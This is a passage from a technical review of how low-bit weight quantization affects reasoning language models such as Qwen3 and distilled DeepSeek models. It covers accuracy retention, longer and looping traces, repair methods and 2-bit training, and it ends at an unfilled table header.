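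Long traces don't seem to make a model more fragile at 3 bits. When retention is calculated for each test and then averaged, Liu and colleagues' 3-bit GPTQ reasoning models kept 90% of their above-chance accuracy at 7B and 94% at 14B. Zhou and colleagues' Qwen3 models, quantized with the same method and run on mostly short tests, kept 81% at 8B and 88% at 14B. The models, tests and calibration text differ (Liu and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on mathematical reasoning that the models had written themselves), but if errors compounded badly over thousands of tokens, the reasoning models should have done worse.

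Other researchers have also found that the smallest models lose the most accuracy. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-0.5B lost over 60% of its accuracy on mathematics, while the 7B model lost 2 to 3%. In a 2025 study of basic arithmetic, quantization lowered a 0.5B model's accuracy from 21.3% to 12.8%, but a 32B model's only from 73.1% to 72.7%. In *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026), retraining Qwen3-0.6B with 3-bit weights gave a MATH-500 score 44.53% above GPTQ's, which is indirect evidence that GPTQ left the model very weak.

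Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, compared two newer reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B, on six tests. At 3 bits with GPTQ, the 4B model's average fell from 72.5% to 67.1%, while the 30B model's barely changed (74.8% to 74.7%). With AWQ, the 4B model lost 26.8 points and the 30B model lost 6.4. The 30B model is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion weights per token. Mixtral, also a mixture-of-experts model, was fragile in Li and colleagues' 2024 tests, so it is a little surprising that the 30B model lost so much less accuracy than the 4B.

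The gap between the 4B and 30B models was wider on a test of tool use, in which a model calls software functions over several turns. With GPTQ at 3 bits, the 4B model fell from 52.1% to 31.4% and the 30B model from 55.9% to 47.3%. Part of the reason may be that Lian and colleagues limited reasoning to 4,096 tokens per step on this test. A model that needs longer traces after quantization can't always finish them within that limit.

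Liu and colleagues also rounded activations and the KV cache. With weights, activations and cache all at 8 bits, the best method lost less than a point at every size. With all three at 4 bits, it lost 10.3 points at 1.5B, 10.4 at 7B, 4.5 at 14B and 2.3 at 32B. These results run against the 2024 finding by Li and colleagues that larger models tolerate activation quantization less well. But the weights were also at 4 bits, and the 1.5B and 7B models have unusually large outliers in the values that feed the cache. With one method that doesn't handle these outliers, storing the cache in 4 bits was enough to cut the 1.5B model's average from 48.7% to 2.5%. Part of the apparent gain from size between 7B and 14B therefore comes from the outliers in the two smaller models.

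### Harder tests lose more points

Liu and colleagues concluded that quantization does up to four times as much damage on hard tests such as AIME as on easy ones such as GSM8K, but some of their results show a larger ratio. With GPTQ at 3 bits, for example, the 7B model lost 9.2 points on AIME and 1.1 on GSM8K. The table gives retention for the 3-bit GPTQ models on each test, in percent.

| Test | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
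|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| MATH-500 | 85 | 96 | 100 | 99 |
| AIME | 46 | 80 | 94 | 93 |
| LiveCodeBench | 58 | 80 | 85 | 75 |
| GPQA-Diamond | −11 | 94 | 93 | 87 |

The 1.5B model kept almost nine-tenths of its school arithmetic but less than half of its competition mathematics, and AIME is where extra parameters helped most among the mathematics tests. By 14B there was nothing left to recover on GSM8K and MATH-500, so the easy tests can't show whether a still larger model would be better protected. (On GPQA-Diamond, the 1.5B model scored just below chance.)

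A simple explanation is that hard problems take more steps, so a small drop in per-step accuracy reduces the chance of a correct answer more, as in the p^5 calculation for GSM8K. On MATH-500, which grades problems from level 1 to level 5, the 14B model with weights, activations and cache at 4 bits matched the 16-bit model overall but lost more than two points at level 5.

The size of the effect depends on how it is measured, though. On MATH-500, the 3-bit 7B model got 44 problems wrong, up from 27 at 16 bits, an increase of 63%. On AIME, the harder test, wrong answers rose by only 17%, from 66 to 77, but the model lost more points and a larger share of its accuracy than on MATH-500. Under Zhou and colleagues' accuracy law, a higher starting score is enough for a model to keep a larger share of its accuracy, so Liu and colleagues' results don't establish that quantization is especially damaging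 to hard reasoning.

The ranking also reverses when the damage is severe. With AWQ at 3 bits, the 1.5B model lost 35.6 points on MATH-500 and 18.3 on AIME. The AIME loss was smaller because the model scored only 21.7 there before quantization.

### Training origin, model family and calibration text

Liu and colleagues compared two 32B reasoning models, QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, and a distilled Qwen model. With AWQ at 3 bits, QwQ lost 15 points on AIME (73.3% to 58.3%) and the distilled model lost 10 (61.7% to 51.7%). Liu and colleagues suggested that distillation gives a model more general and stable internal representations, while reinforcement learning teaches it highly specialised behaviour that is easier to disturb.

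That explanation is a guess, and the effect disappears with GPTQ. At 3 bits, QwQ lost 0.8 points on AIME and the distilled model lost 4.2. Averaged over all five tests, QwQ lost 2.2 points with GPTQ and the distilled model lost 4.8, but with AWQ, QwQ lost 5.2 and the distilled model lost 3.2. With one pair of models and opposite results from the two methods, there isn't good evidence that reinforcement learning makes a model fragile.

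Model family matters more, and the distilled LLaMA models make a useful check on parameter count.

| Average change in points | LLaMA-8B | LLaMA-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit AWQ | −3.4 | −2.6 |
| 4-bit GPTQ | −1.6 | −3.3 |
| 3-bit AWQ | −13.4 | −7.2 |
| 3-bit GPTQ | −27.0 | −9.3 |

Within the family, the larger model lost much less at 3 bits. But the 70B LLaMA lost more than Qwen models with a fifth or a tenth as many weights. With AWQ it kept 90% of its above-chance accuracy, about the same as the 7B Qwen (88%). DeepSeek distilled both families on the same data, so the difference probably comes from the original models, which were trained on different text with different settings. Parameter count predicts relative losses within a family but is a poor guide across families.

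Calibration text had a large effect on GPTQ. Liu and colleagues' tests of the 1.5B model at 3 bits support Zhou and colleagues' advice to match the calibration text to the task. The model averaged 28.3% when calibrated on Wikipedia articles and 38.1% when calibrated on mathematical reasoning, so the change reduced the quantization loss from 20.5 points to 10.7. AWQ gained only 1.8 points from the same change. Lian and colleagues found an even larger effect on Qwen3-4B at 3 bits, where switching GPTQ's calibration text from Wikipedia to mathematical traces raised average accuracy from 28% to 65%. Much of the apparent damage to a small model at 3 bits may therefore come from its publisher's choice of calibration text.

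### A 3-bit 32B model and a 16-bit 7B model

Liu and colleagues also plotted accuracy on LiveCodeBench against file size, which matters to someone with a fixed amount of memory. A 3-bit 32B model takes up about 14.5 GB, close to the size of a 7B model at 16 bits. At 3 bits with AWQ, the distilled 32B model scored 51.9% and QwQ scored 53.0%, about 17 points above the 16-bit 7B model's 35.4%.

The result is solid, but the 7B model at 16 bits is a weak baseline because most of its precision is wasted. Rounded to 4 bits, it scored 35.8% in about a quarter of the memory. The 14B model at 8 bits is a better use of 14 or 15 GB. Liu and colleagues' versions of that model, with 8-bit weights, activations and cache, scored 48.9% to 51.1% on LiveCodeBench, depending on the method, and averaged 70.6% to 72.9% over the five tests. The 3-bit 32B model with AWQ scored 51.9% and averaged 71.3%, so it did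 about as well as the 8-bit 14B model despite having more than twice as many weights. Kim and colleagues' AIME results for Qwen3 at 8 and 4 bits are consistent with this.

Four bits was a better compromise than 3 in the study. With AWQ, the 4-bit 14B model scored 49.3% on LiveCodeBench, within three points of the 3-bit 32B model, while using far less memory. Large models are also slower. When Liu and colleagues plotted accuracy against the time needed to complete LiveCodeBench, the 4-bit models offered a better trade-off than the 8-bit and 16-bit ones.

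### Whether quantization makes traces longer

Reading fewer bits per token saves time only if the model doesn't write more tokens. Liu and colleagues reported in their summary that, "contrary to expectations", quantized models don't produce longer outputs. But in June 2026, Lian and colleagues reported that quantized models often write longer traces even when their answers are still correct.

Lian and colleagues measured this with an inflation ratio, which compares the average trace length on a test before and after quantization:

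inflation = (quantized length − full-precision length) / full-precision length × 100%

For example, on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, Qwen3-30B wrote an average of 3,330 tokens at 16 bits and 5,114 at 3 bits with GPTQ, an inflation of 54%. The table gives the average over the six reasoning tests, in percent. HQQ is a rounding method that needs no calibration text, and ParoQuant rotates pairs of channels before rounding to even out their values.

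| Method | 4B, 4-bit | 30B, 4-bit | 4B, 3-bit | 30B, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to nearest | 42.5 | 43.0 | – | – |
| AWQ | 8.2 | 14.4 | 276.1 | 32.8 |
| GPTQ | 12.0 | 3.7 | 48.7 | 19.0 |
| HQQ | 6.0 | 3.9 | 292.1 | 60.1 |
| ParoQuant | 4.7 | – | 24.5 | – |

At 3 bits, the larger model's traces grew about one-eighth as much as the smaller model's with AWQ, and about 40% as much with GPTQ. At 4 bits, with anything better than plain rounding, traces grew by 4% to 14% and size gave no consistent benefit. A single test can change these averages substantially. With AWQ at 4 bits, the 4B model's traces grew by 8.2% on average, but the average would be 2.6% without MBPP, where they grew by 36%. They got slightly shorter on GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond. Each test had at most 100 questions.

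The two studies disagree less than their summaries suggest. In their more detailed results, Liu and colleagues report that output length closely matches the 16-bit model's under mild quantization, such as 4-bit weights, and grows at 3 bits, most clearly in the 1.5B model. Lian and colleagues also found that traces grow at 3 bits and grow most in small models. They report inflation at 4 bits too, but an increase of 4% to 14% would look like a close match on a graph, so Liu and colleagues would probably call it no change.

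*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) is easier to compare with Liu and colleagues' study because all five of its models also appear there. With 4-bit weights, the distilled 1.5B model's traces stayed close to their 16-bit length. At 3 bits on MATH-500, they grew from 5,200 tokens to 6,800 with GPTQ and 23,400 with AWQ. The 14B model's traces grew modestly. Across 28 pairs of model and quantization setting, those that lost more accuracy tended to have traces that grew more (a rank correlation of −0.73).

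In the earlier study, Liu and colleagues may also have missed some of the growth in trace length because they stopped every trace at 32,768 tokens. On LiveCodeBench, Lotfi and colleagues' 3-bit 1.5B model averaged 38,800 tokens, so Lotfi and colleagues must have set a higher limit. Lian and colleagues' 3-bit Qwen3-4B averaged as many as 61,590 tokens on the same benchmark.

Lian and colleagues' claim about correct answers is harder to assess. The best evidence for it is the 30B model with GPTQ at 3 bits, which kept its accuracy almost exactly while its traces grew by 19%. They also divided the questions by whether the 16-bit model had answered them correctly, and found that traces grew more, and more consistently, on the ones it had got right. They inferred that the quantized model needs extra steps to reach an answer that the original reached directly. Some of the difference could be a selection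 effect, because a model's trace is often short on the questions it gets right, and any disturbance would tend to lengthen short traces and shorten long ones. Comparing two sampled runs of the 16-bit model would show how much of the difference arises without quantization, but Lian and colleagues generated every answer at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely token.

Even a modest increase in trace length can cancel the time saved by generating tokens faster. A 4-bit Qwen3-4B should generate tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as the 16-bit version, but it took 292 seconds to complete the BBH questions, compared with 285 seconds at 16 bits. Neither retention nor file size measures this lost time. Forcing quantized models to write more does not remedy their lost accuracy. Liu and colleagues lengthened traces by inserting "wait", as Kim and colleagues did. Accuracy generally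 rose with length, but more slowly for the quantized models than for the 16-bit ones, and it fell when traces became very long.

### Correct answers that the model abandons

Lotfi and colleagues sorted the distilled 1.5B model's wrong answers on MATH-500 by type to see what filled the extra tokens. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge after checking it against human labels. They counted an error as overthinking if the model reached the right answer somewhere in its trace but didn't give it as the final answer. The 16-bit model made 72 errors, of which 19 were overthinking. With AWQ at 3 bits, it made 265 errors, of which 139 were overthinking.

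By that count, overthinking explains 120 of the 193 additional errors, or 62%. With GPTQ, the 1.5B model made about 142 errors, 39 of them from overthinking, so overthinking explains only 20 of the 70 additional errors. Most of the additional errors with GPTQ were ordinary failures to find the answer.

They then fed both versions of the model the same text and compared their probabilities for each next token. The two differed most on words that open a new line of reasoning, such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and least on mathematical symbols and formatting. The differences were concentrated where the 16-bit model was unsure what to write next (a correlation of 0.92). This makes sense because a small error can change which token the model picks when several are almost equally likely, but not when one is much more likely than the rest. The next token is usually obvious in the middle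 of a calculation, whereas the choice between finishing and checking again after a result is much closer.

To test whether these words cause the lost accuracy, Lotfi and colleagues lowered the scores of 50 of them by a fixed amount at every step. Traces became 12% to 23% shorter on average, accuracy mostly held or improved, and overthinking errors fell by up to 58%. Lowering the scores of 50 random tokens had no consistent effect, and doing so for the 50 least affected tokens made traces up to 41% longer. This is good evidence that part of the loss comes from models failing to stop, since a penalty on hesitation words can't restore knowledge or skill that rounding removed. Lian and colleagues tried two blunter measures, penalising every repeated token and asking the model to be brief. Both shortened the traces but often lowered accuracy.

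Overthinking might explain why small models lose so much more accuracy at 3 bits than large ones, if rounding makes them reopen finished solutions more often. But Lotfi and colleagues sorted errors by type only for the 1.5B model, so we don't know whether larger models abandon fewer correct answers or just make fewer mistakes of every kind. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) reproduced the problem in a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which hesitated and looped more with 2-bit weights but scored only moderately lower on MATH-500.

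## Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B at two bits: how the reasoning fails

At 3 bits, reasoning models tend to write longer traces, and at 2 bits many traces never end. Alimaskina and colleagues studied this in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, using ready-made 2-bit files that they describe as "GPTQ-style". They kept activations at 16 bits and allowed up to 32,000 reasoning tokens per problem.

They ran nine tests: GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond, the 2026 AIME, WinoGrande, PIQA, StrategyQA, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. They report no AIME result for the 8B model. The table gives accuracy and retention in percent for the four hardest or most mathematical tests.

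| Test | 32B, 16-bit | 32B, 2-bit | 32B, retention | 8B, 16-bit | 8B, 2-bit | 8B, retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.8 | 93.3 | 97 | 96.1 | 52.7 | 55 |
| MATH-500 | 93.0 | 65.0 | 70 | 92.4 | 17.2 | 19 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 66.2 | 42.9 | 44 | 59.1 | 17.2 | −23 |
| AIME 2026 | 70.0 | 16.7 | 24 | – | – | – |

At 16 bits, the two models score within a point of each other on GSM8K and MATH-500. At 2 bits, the 32B model leads by 41 points on GSM8K and 48 on MATH-500, almost entirely because it lost less accuracy in quantization. But on AIME, the 32B model fell from 21 correct answers out of 30 at 16 bits to 5 at 2 bits.

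The 2-bit 32B model is also a poor use of memory. Alimaskina and colleagues tested the 8B model with 4-bit weights and activations, and it averaged 80.9% on the eight tests that both models took. The 2-bit 32B model averaged 78.5%, although its weights take up at least 8 GB and those of a 4-bit 8B model take up less than 6 GB.

### Loops and unclosed traces

Alimaskina and colleagues looked for the cause of these losses in the traces. They measured the closed-trace rate, which is the share of traces that the model closes, and the loop rate, which is the share in which it gets stuck repeating itself. They counted a trace as looping if the same run of 20 tokens occurred at least four times within 1,024 tokens.

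On MATH-500, the 2-bit 8B model looped on 90% of problems and wrote an average of 28,800 tokens. The 2-bit 32B model looped on 18% and averaged 7,300. At 4 bits, both models closed at least 99.9% of their traces.

Across all combinations of model and test, the change in loop rate had a correlation of −0.85 with the change in accuracy, so accuracy tended to fall more where quantization added more loops. The correlation for the change in closed-trace rate was +0.73. The rank correlations were −0.88 for loops and +0.90 for closed traces. These correlations don't establish that loops cause wrong answers, since a model may start repeating itself because it can't solve the problem.

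The loops come from two failures. In a path-finding failure, the model starts repeating itself before writing an answer the scoring program can read. In a commitment failure, it writes an answer but keeps checking, revising or restating it. A commitment failure resembles the overthinking Lotfi and colleagues counted at 3 bits, except that the answer can be wrong. Both failures became more common at 2 bits. The 32B model looped mostly on AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, while the 8B model looped on almost every test.

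The scoring program accepts answers from unclosed traces, which raises the 8B model's score. On GSM8K the model closed only 27% of its traces but scored 52.7%, so at least 25 percentage points of its score came from unclosed traces. Under Sukthanker and Cameron's stricter rule, it could have scored at most 27%.

Qwen3-8B doesn't repeat itself much more than Qwen3-32B before quantization. *ARBOR* (2026) compared full-precision Qwen3 models on the same problems and sorted their reasoning errors into types. Several kinds of repetition became rarer between 1.7B and 8B, but only one kept falling between 8B and 32B. Models at all three sizes were about equally likely to make further attempts after reaching an answer. Quantization therefore causes most of the large gap in looping between the 8B and 32B models at 2 bits.

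Low-bit models may fail because they drift into text that they can't continue sensibly. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes a Qwen3-0.6B model with an average of 2.79 bits per weight, retrained to imitate its full-precision version. On MATH-500, 95% of its traces ran to the token limit and 70% ended in repetition, compared with 27% and 12% at full precision. The two versions stopped at similar rates over the first few dozen tokens, but the rates then diverged. During retraining, the model learned to continue well-formed solutions, but in use it had to continue text containing its own mistakes.

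That experiment always took the most likely next token, which encourages loops. When Alimaskina and colleagues switched the 2-bit 32B model to this method from sampling at the recommended temperature of 0.6, its loop rate on MATH-500 rose from 18% to 29% and its accuracy fell from 65.0% to 60.6%. The 8B model looped on more than 90% of problems with either method.

Two-bit weights don't always produce loops. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) tested a mixture-of-experts reasoning model on 120 problems with a limit of 16,000 tokens. The 2-bit version solved 107 and the 4-bit version 110, and neither ended a trace in a verbatim loop. Loops appeared only after the researchers also deleted three-quarters of the experts, the blocks of weights the model chooses from for each token. Sukthanker and Cameron's 2-bit Qwen3-14B closed more than 96% of its traces on MATH-500. These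 models differ from Alimaskina and colleagues' in both size and quantization method, so we can't tell which difference prevented the loops.

### Four regimes

Alimaskina and colleagues grouped the combinations of model and test by the accuracy lost and the closed-trace rate:

- Stable: accuracy stays close to full precision and the model closes its traces.
- Precision-sensitive: accuracy drops, but the model still closes its traces.
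- Process-degraded: the model remains partly useful but often fails to finish its reasoning.
- Collapse: the 2-bit model is too inaccurate to use without help.

| Test | 32B, points lost | 32B, traces closed (%) | 32B, regime | 8B, points lost | 8B, traces closed (%) | 8B, regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.4 | 99.9 | stable | 9.2 | 85.8 | process-degraded |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.8 | 99.8 | stable | 17.5 | 76.0 | process-degraded |
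| GSM8K | 2.5 | 99.8 | stable | 43.4 | 27.1 | process-degraded |
| PIQA | 5.5 | 99.7 | precision-sensitive | 20.7 | 53.1 | process-degraded |
| StrategyQA | 5.5 | 99.9 | precision-sensitive | 10.9 | 81.1 | process-degraded |
| WinoGrande | 11.0 | 98.0 | precision-sensitive | 28.9 | 32.0 | process-degraded |
| GPQA-Diamond | 23.2 | 80.8 | process-degraded | 41.9 | 31.3 | collapse |
| MATH-500 | 28.0 | 84.2 | process-degraded | 75.2 | 23.6 | collapse |
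| AIME 2026 | 53.3 | 66.7 | collapse | – | – | – |

The 8B model is in a worse regime than the 32B model on all eight tests run on both. The difference is clearest on GSM8K, where the 32B model finishes nearly every trace and the 8B model leaves almost three-quarters unfinished. Whether a test is safe at 2 bits therefore depends on the model.

For the 8B model, ranking the eight tests by closed-trace rate gives exactly the same order as ranking them by accuracy loss. The two rankings agree nearly as well for the 32B model, but its closed-trace rate is a poor guide to its losses on the easier tests. On WinoGrande it closed 98% of its traces, yet its accuracy fell 11 points. Alimaskina and colleagues attribute such losses to local mistakes with facts, relations or commonsense cues, though they didn't test that directly.

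The boundaries between regimes are loose because they are based on raw points lost, which don't account for chance. The 8B model scores 52.4% on WinoGrande, which is barely better than guessing and a retention of only 8%. This is a collapse, but it is listed in the table as process-degraded. The 32B model has almost the same retention on WinoGrande (71%) and MATH-500 (70%), yet the two are in different regimes.

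### Extra tokens

A low token limit can hide loops by cutting them short. To measure this, Alimaskina and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on GPQA-Diamond with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. They also calculated the commit gap, the fraction of a trace that comes after the first readable answer:

commit gap = (trace length − position of first answer) / trace length

A model that first gives an answer at token 5,000 and stops at token 20,000 has a commit gap of 0.75.

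At 16 bits, a higher token limit raised accuracy and reduced the commit gap, so the model used the extra tokens to solve more problems and then stopped. At 2 bits, accuracy stayed nearly flat while the traces grew much longer and the commit gap rose sharply. The experiment covers one model and one test, but it suggests that a limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens would make a 2-bit reasoning model look faster than it is. Such a limit would also understate the accuracy loss, because it lowers the full-precision model's accuracy too.

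In the process-degraded regime, the longer traces outweigh the time saved by reading fewer bits. Running one problem at a time, the 2-bit models generated tokens 1.6 times as fast as the 16-bit models at 8B and 3.0 times as fast at 32B. But the average trace in this regime grew from about 1,800 tokens to 12,200, so the 2-bit models' overall speed was 0.23 times that of full precision. In the stable regime, where traces stayed short, they were 2.6 times as fast.

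### Repairs with help from the full-precision model

Alimaskina and colleagues tried two repairs. In the first, the 16-bit model writes a short plan and the 2-bit model follows it. The second, which they call loop rescue, checks for repetition while the 2-bit model writes. When the program finds repetition, it stops the model and returns its answer if it has already given a readable one. Otherwise, the program discards the trace and the 16-bit model solves the problem from the beginning. The table gives accuracy in percent.

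| Model and test | 16-bit | 2-bit | 2-bit with plan | 2-bit with loop rescue | 2-bit with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, MATH-500 | 93.0 | 65.0 | 80.6 | 73.2 | 87.2 |
| 32B, GPQA-Diamond | 66.2 | 42.9 | 48.2 | 52.5 | 51.8 |
| 32B, AIME 2026 | 70.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| 8B, GSM8K | 96.1 | 52.7 | 65.7 | 74.5 | 80.1 |
| 8B, MATH-500 | 92.4 | 17.2 | 26.4 | 74.2 | 76.2 |
| 8B, GPQA-Diamond | 59.1 | 17.2 | 17.2 | 48.0 | 52.5 |

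Given a plan, the 2-bit model still does the reasoning, so these gains show ability that remained after quantization. The 32B model solved 78 more problems on MATH-500 with a plan, which means it could carry out many solutions that it couldn't organise by itself. Some of the gain may come from the plan's content, since an outline can reveal the key step. Testing the model with plans it wrote itself at 2 bits would show how much.

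Plans raised accuracy by an average of 6.4 points in the process-degraded regime and by almost nothing in the stable and precision-sensitive regimes. Alimaskina and colleagues say this supports their grouping, because a plan should help a model that loses track of its reasoning and not one that gets a fact wrong. But the kind of test seems to matter as much as the regime. The three largest gains were on MATH-500 and GSM8K, including 9.2 points for the 8B model on MATH-500, where it had collapsed. The 8B model gained only one or two points on WinoGrande and StrategyQA, though it was process-degraded on both.

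The gains from loop rescue come mostly from rerunning problems on the full-precision model, which supplies new correct answers. Stopping a looping 2-bit model early mainly saves tokens. The program that scored the unrepaired 2-bit models already took the last answer in a trace, even if the model never stopped, so returning a looping model's earlier answer changes the score only when the model would have replaced that answer later.

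For the 8B model on MATH-500, loop rescue added 57 points, or 285 problems. If none of that gain came from early stopping, the 16-bit model must have rerun at least 285 of the 500 problems. The speed figures are consistent with this. In the collapse regime, the system with loop rescue ran 1.09 times as fast as the 16-bit models alone, so the 2-bit models saved almost no time. In the process-degraded regime, where the 2-bit models did more of the work, loop rescue raised the speed to 2.2 times that of full precision.

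Loop rescue also requires access to the 16-bit model, which has about 65 GB of weights for Qwen3-32B. It can save time on a machine with room for that model, but it doesn't help someone who chose 2 bits because the 16-bit model didn't fit.

Stopping a model early is risky because it may write something that looks like an answer before it has finished working. *BitCal-TTS* (2026) tested rules that stop 4-bit models once an answer appears and seems settled. At 3B, its rule stopped too soon and gave a wrong answer on 63% of problems, though this happened less often at 7B and 14B. Waiting for a loop is more cautious. On MATH-500, Alimaskina and colleagues' loop detector raised the 2-bit 32B model's accuracy to 73%, while a detector based on signs of uncertainty, such as hesitation words, reached 69%.

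### Why another 2-bit Qwen3-8B scored near zero

Alimaskina and colleagues' results are far better than those in Zhou and colleagues' comparison of Qwen3 sizes, where almost nothing survived 2-bit GPTQ at 8B or 14B. On the five tests that appear in both studies, Alimaskina and colleagues' 2-bit 8B model kept an average of 55%.

The 2025 Qwen3 study by Zheng and colleagues, which includes a 32B model, uses four of the same tests as Alimaskina and colleagues. The table gives retention at 2 bits, in percent.

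| Test | 32B, Alimaskina and colleagues | 32B, Zheng and colleagues | 8B, Alimaskina and colleagues | 8B, Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 99 | 14 | 87 | 5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 97 | 2 | 74 | −14 |
| PIQA | 87 | 34 | 46 | 21 |
| WinoGrande | 71 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The studies prompted the models differently. Alimaskina and colleagues let them reason at length before answering. Zheng and colleagues apparently didn't, since their 16-bit 32B model scored 57.8% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 95.2% in the newer study. Zhou and colleagues used multiple-choice scoring for most tests and don't say whether Qwen3's thinking mode was on. But letting a GPTQ model reason doesn't prevent it from failing at 2 bits, since Qwen3-8B still averaged near zero in *Right On Q*.

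Group size could explain some of the difference. Zheng and colleagues used groups of 128. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Alimaskina and colleagues give their group size, but the latter took their files from The Kaitchup, a publisher of quantized models whose 2-bit version of QwQ-32B has groups of 32. Group size is unlikely to explain all of the difference, because smaller groups didn't restore reasoning in Zhou and colleagues' scaling-law study of GPTQ.

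The effect of calibration text is harder to assess. Zheng and colleagues used 128 samples of general web text, and the source is not given in the other two studies. The choice of calibration text had a large effect on GPTQ at 3 bits, but no one has reported the same comparison for these 2-bit models.

The most likely explanation is that Alimaskina and colleagues' files weren't made with GPTQ. The Kaitchup quantized QwQ-32B with AutoRound, an Intel method that uses a short training process to decide whether to round each weight up or down, and then saved the result in GPTQ's file format. Benjamin Marie, who runs The Kaitchup, also lists his articles on 2-bit Qwen3 under AutoRound. He describes the method as lying between quantization-aware training and post-training quantization, and it could plausibly preserve reasoning that GPTQ destroys.

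This is still indirect evidence, because The Kaitchup has used more than one recipe. The name of its *Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct-gptqmodel-2bit* suggests it was made with GPTQModel, a program that implements GPTQ. Group sizes also seem to vary. The Kaitchup's *Qwen2.5 Coder 32B Instruct AutoRound GPTQ 2bit* has the same architecture as QwQ-32B but stores 3.77 billion values instead of 4.55 billion, which fits groups of 128 rather than 32. The Kaitchup warns on that model's page that it works well only on simple coding problems with short token sequences, as one would expect of a model whose reasoning breaks down in long traces.

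The uncertainty about the recipe also affects the comparison between 8B and 32B. If The Kaitchup quantized the two Qwen3 models with different methods or group sizes, part of the 32B model's advantage comes from the recipe rather than its parameter count. Running both GPTQ's and The Kaitchup's files through the same prompts and scoring program would separate these effects. Until someone does, the 32B model's 93.3% on GSM8K shows that 2-bit weights can support multi-step arithmetic at that size, but not that size alone made it possible, since Zheng and colleagues' 2-bit model had just as many weights and scored near chance on most tests.

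## Two-bit models trained to keep their reasoning, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters

The Kaitchup's 2-bit files don't show whether Qwen3-32B keeps its reasoning because of its size or its recipe. Sukthanker and Cameron come closer to separating the two by tuning a quantization method called ThinkBit on Qwen3-1.7B, applying the same settings to Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and running the same tests on all three. The last training run used 2.1 billion tokens for the 1.7B model and 1.1 billion for the others, but that difference should, if anything, favour the smallest model.

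### The five stages of ThinkBit

ThinkBit stores each weight as a small integer, or codeword, and multiplies it by a 16-bit scale that 128 weights share. Each weight matrix uses a grid with three levels (ternary), four levels (2-bit) or eight levels (3-bit). Including the scales, the three grids take up 1.71, 2.125 and 3.125 bits per weight.

The method starts by choosing a grid for each matrix. Rounding does more harm in some matrices than in others, and Sukthanker and Cameron estimate how much from a small amount of calibration text:

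sensitivity = average |x|² × average |g|²

Here x is the matrix's input and g is the gradient of the loss at its output, which measures how strongly a small change there would affect the model's predictions. The program multiplies each matrix's sensitivity by the rounding error of each grid, then looks for the combination with the smallest total at an average of 2 bits per weight. Without added constraints, it almost never picks the 2-bit grid, because that grid leaves an error of 14.6% of the weights' variance, while a mixture of ternary and 3-bit matrices that also averages 2 bits leaves about 14.3%. The finished "2-bit" Qwen3-1.7B has 75% ternary weights, 19% 3-bit weights and 6% 2-bit weights.

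The next stage is a search for good codewords, because rounding every weight to its nearest level ignores how errors in different weights add up or cancel. For the 2-bit and 3-bit matrices, the search starts from GPTQ's rounding. The ternary matrices, which hold most of the weights, skip GPTQ and instead go through a preliminary search, one matrix at a time. The main search then gives each weight a probability for each level it might take, adjusts all the probabilities in a layer together to bring the layer's output as close as possible to the original, and keeps the most likely level for each weight. After this stage the 1.7B model solved only 14.8% of MATH-500.

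The third stage, recalibration, freezes the codewords and trains the scales and a few multipliers that control the size of the hidden states. The scales and multipliers together make up less than 1% of the model's numbers. The training pushes the model's next-token probabilities towards those of the full-precision model. Half of the scales moved by 6% or less, yet the MATH-500 score rose from 14.8% to 47.5%.

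Recalibration moved the weights slightly further from the originals, raising their relative squared error from 0.386 to 0.393, although scales chosen to fit the weights would have cut it to 0.277. The hidden states also moved further from the full-precision ones, from a relative error of 0.21 to 0.28. Only the final probabilities got closer, because training had adjusted the scales in one layer to offset rounding errors in others. Zhou and colleagues linked better retention to a higher signal-to-noise ratio in the hidden states. Here the noise grew while the MATH-500 score tripled, so that ratio probably predicts retention only in models that haven't been trained after rounding.

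The fourth stage is quantization-aware training (QAT), which lets the codewords change. Each weight gets a more precise value that starts halfway between its codeword and its original weight, and the codeword changes when training pushes this value past a rounding boundary. When the values started exactly on the codewords, fewer than 0.003% of the codewords changed. With the halfway start, training changed 6.4% of them, almost all by one step towards the original weight.

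Whether QAT helps reasoning depends on the training text. The first mixture included the model's own full-precision replies, cut off at 4,096 tokens, so it contained no complete long traces. QAT on this mixture lowered the 1.7B model's MATH-500 score from 47.5% to 43.0%. Sukthanker and Cameron then trained for longer on a mixture that was about 60% reasoning traces, including complete ones by the model itself. This training raised the score from 46.7% to 73.0%, starting from a recalibrated model whose output head and embeddings were also at 2 bits.

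The final stage chooses between the recalibrated model and the QAT model. Each model answers MATH training problems that don't appear in MATH-500, with four attempts per problem. If one is significantly better, the program keeps it. Otherwise it keeps the smaller file, or the recalibrated model if the files are the same size. On 500 such problems, the QAT model won clearly at 1.7B (63.1% to 45.0%) and narrowly at 8B (88.3% to 86.2%). At 14B the difference wasn't significant, and Sukthanker and Cameron kept the QAT model, against their own rule. The choice matters little because the two score 94.8% and 94.4% on MATH-500.

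### Harder tests need a larger model

The table gives accuracy and retention in percent for the selected models. The AIME figures are averages over 16 attempts at each of the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025.

| Test | 1.7B, 16-bit | 1.7B, 2-bit | 1.7B, retention | 8B, 16-bit | 8B, 2-bit | 8B, retention | 14B, 16-bit | 14B, 2-bit | 14B, retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
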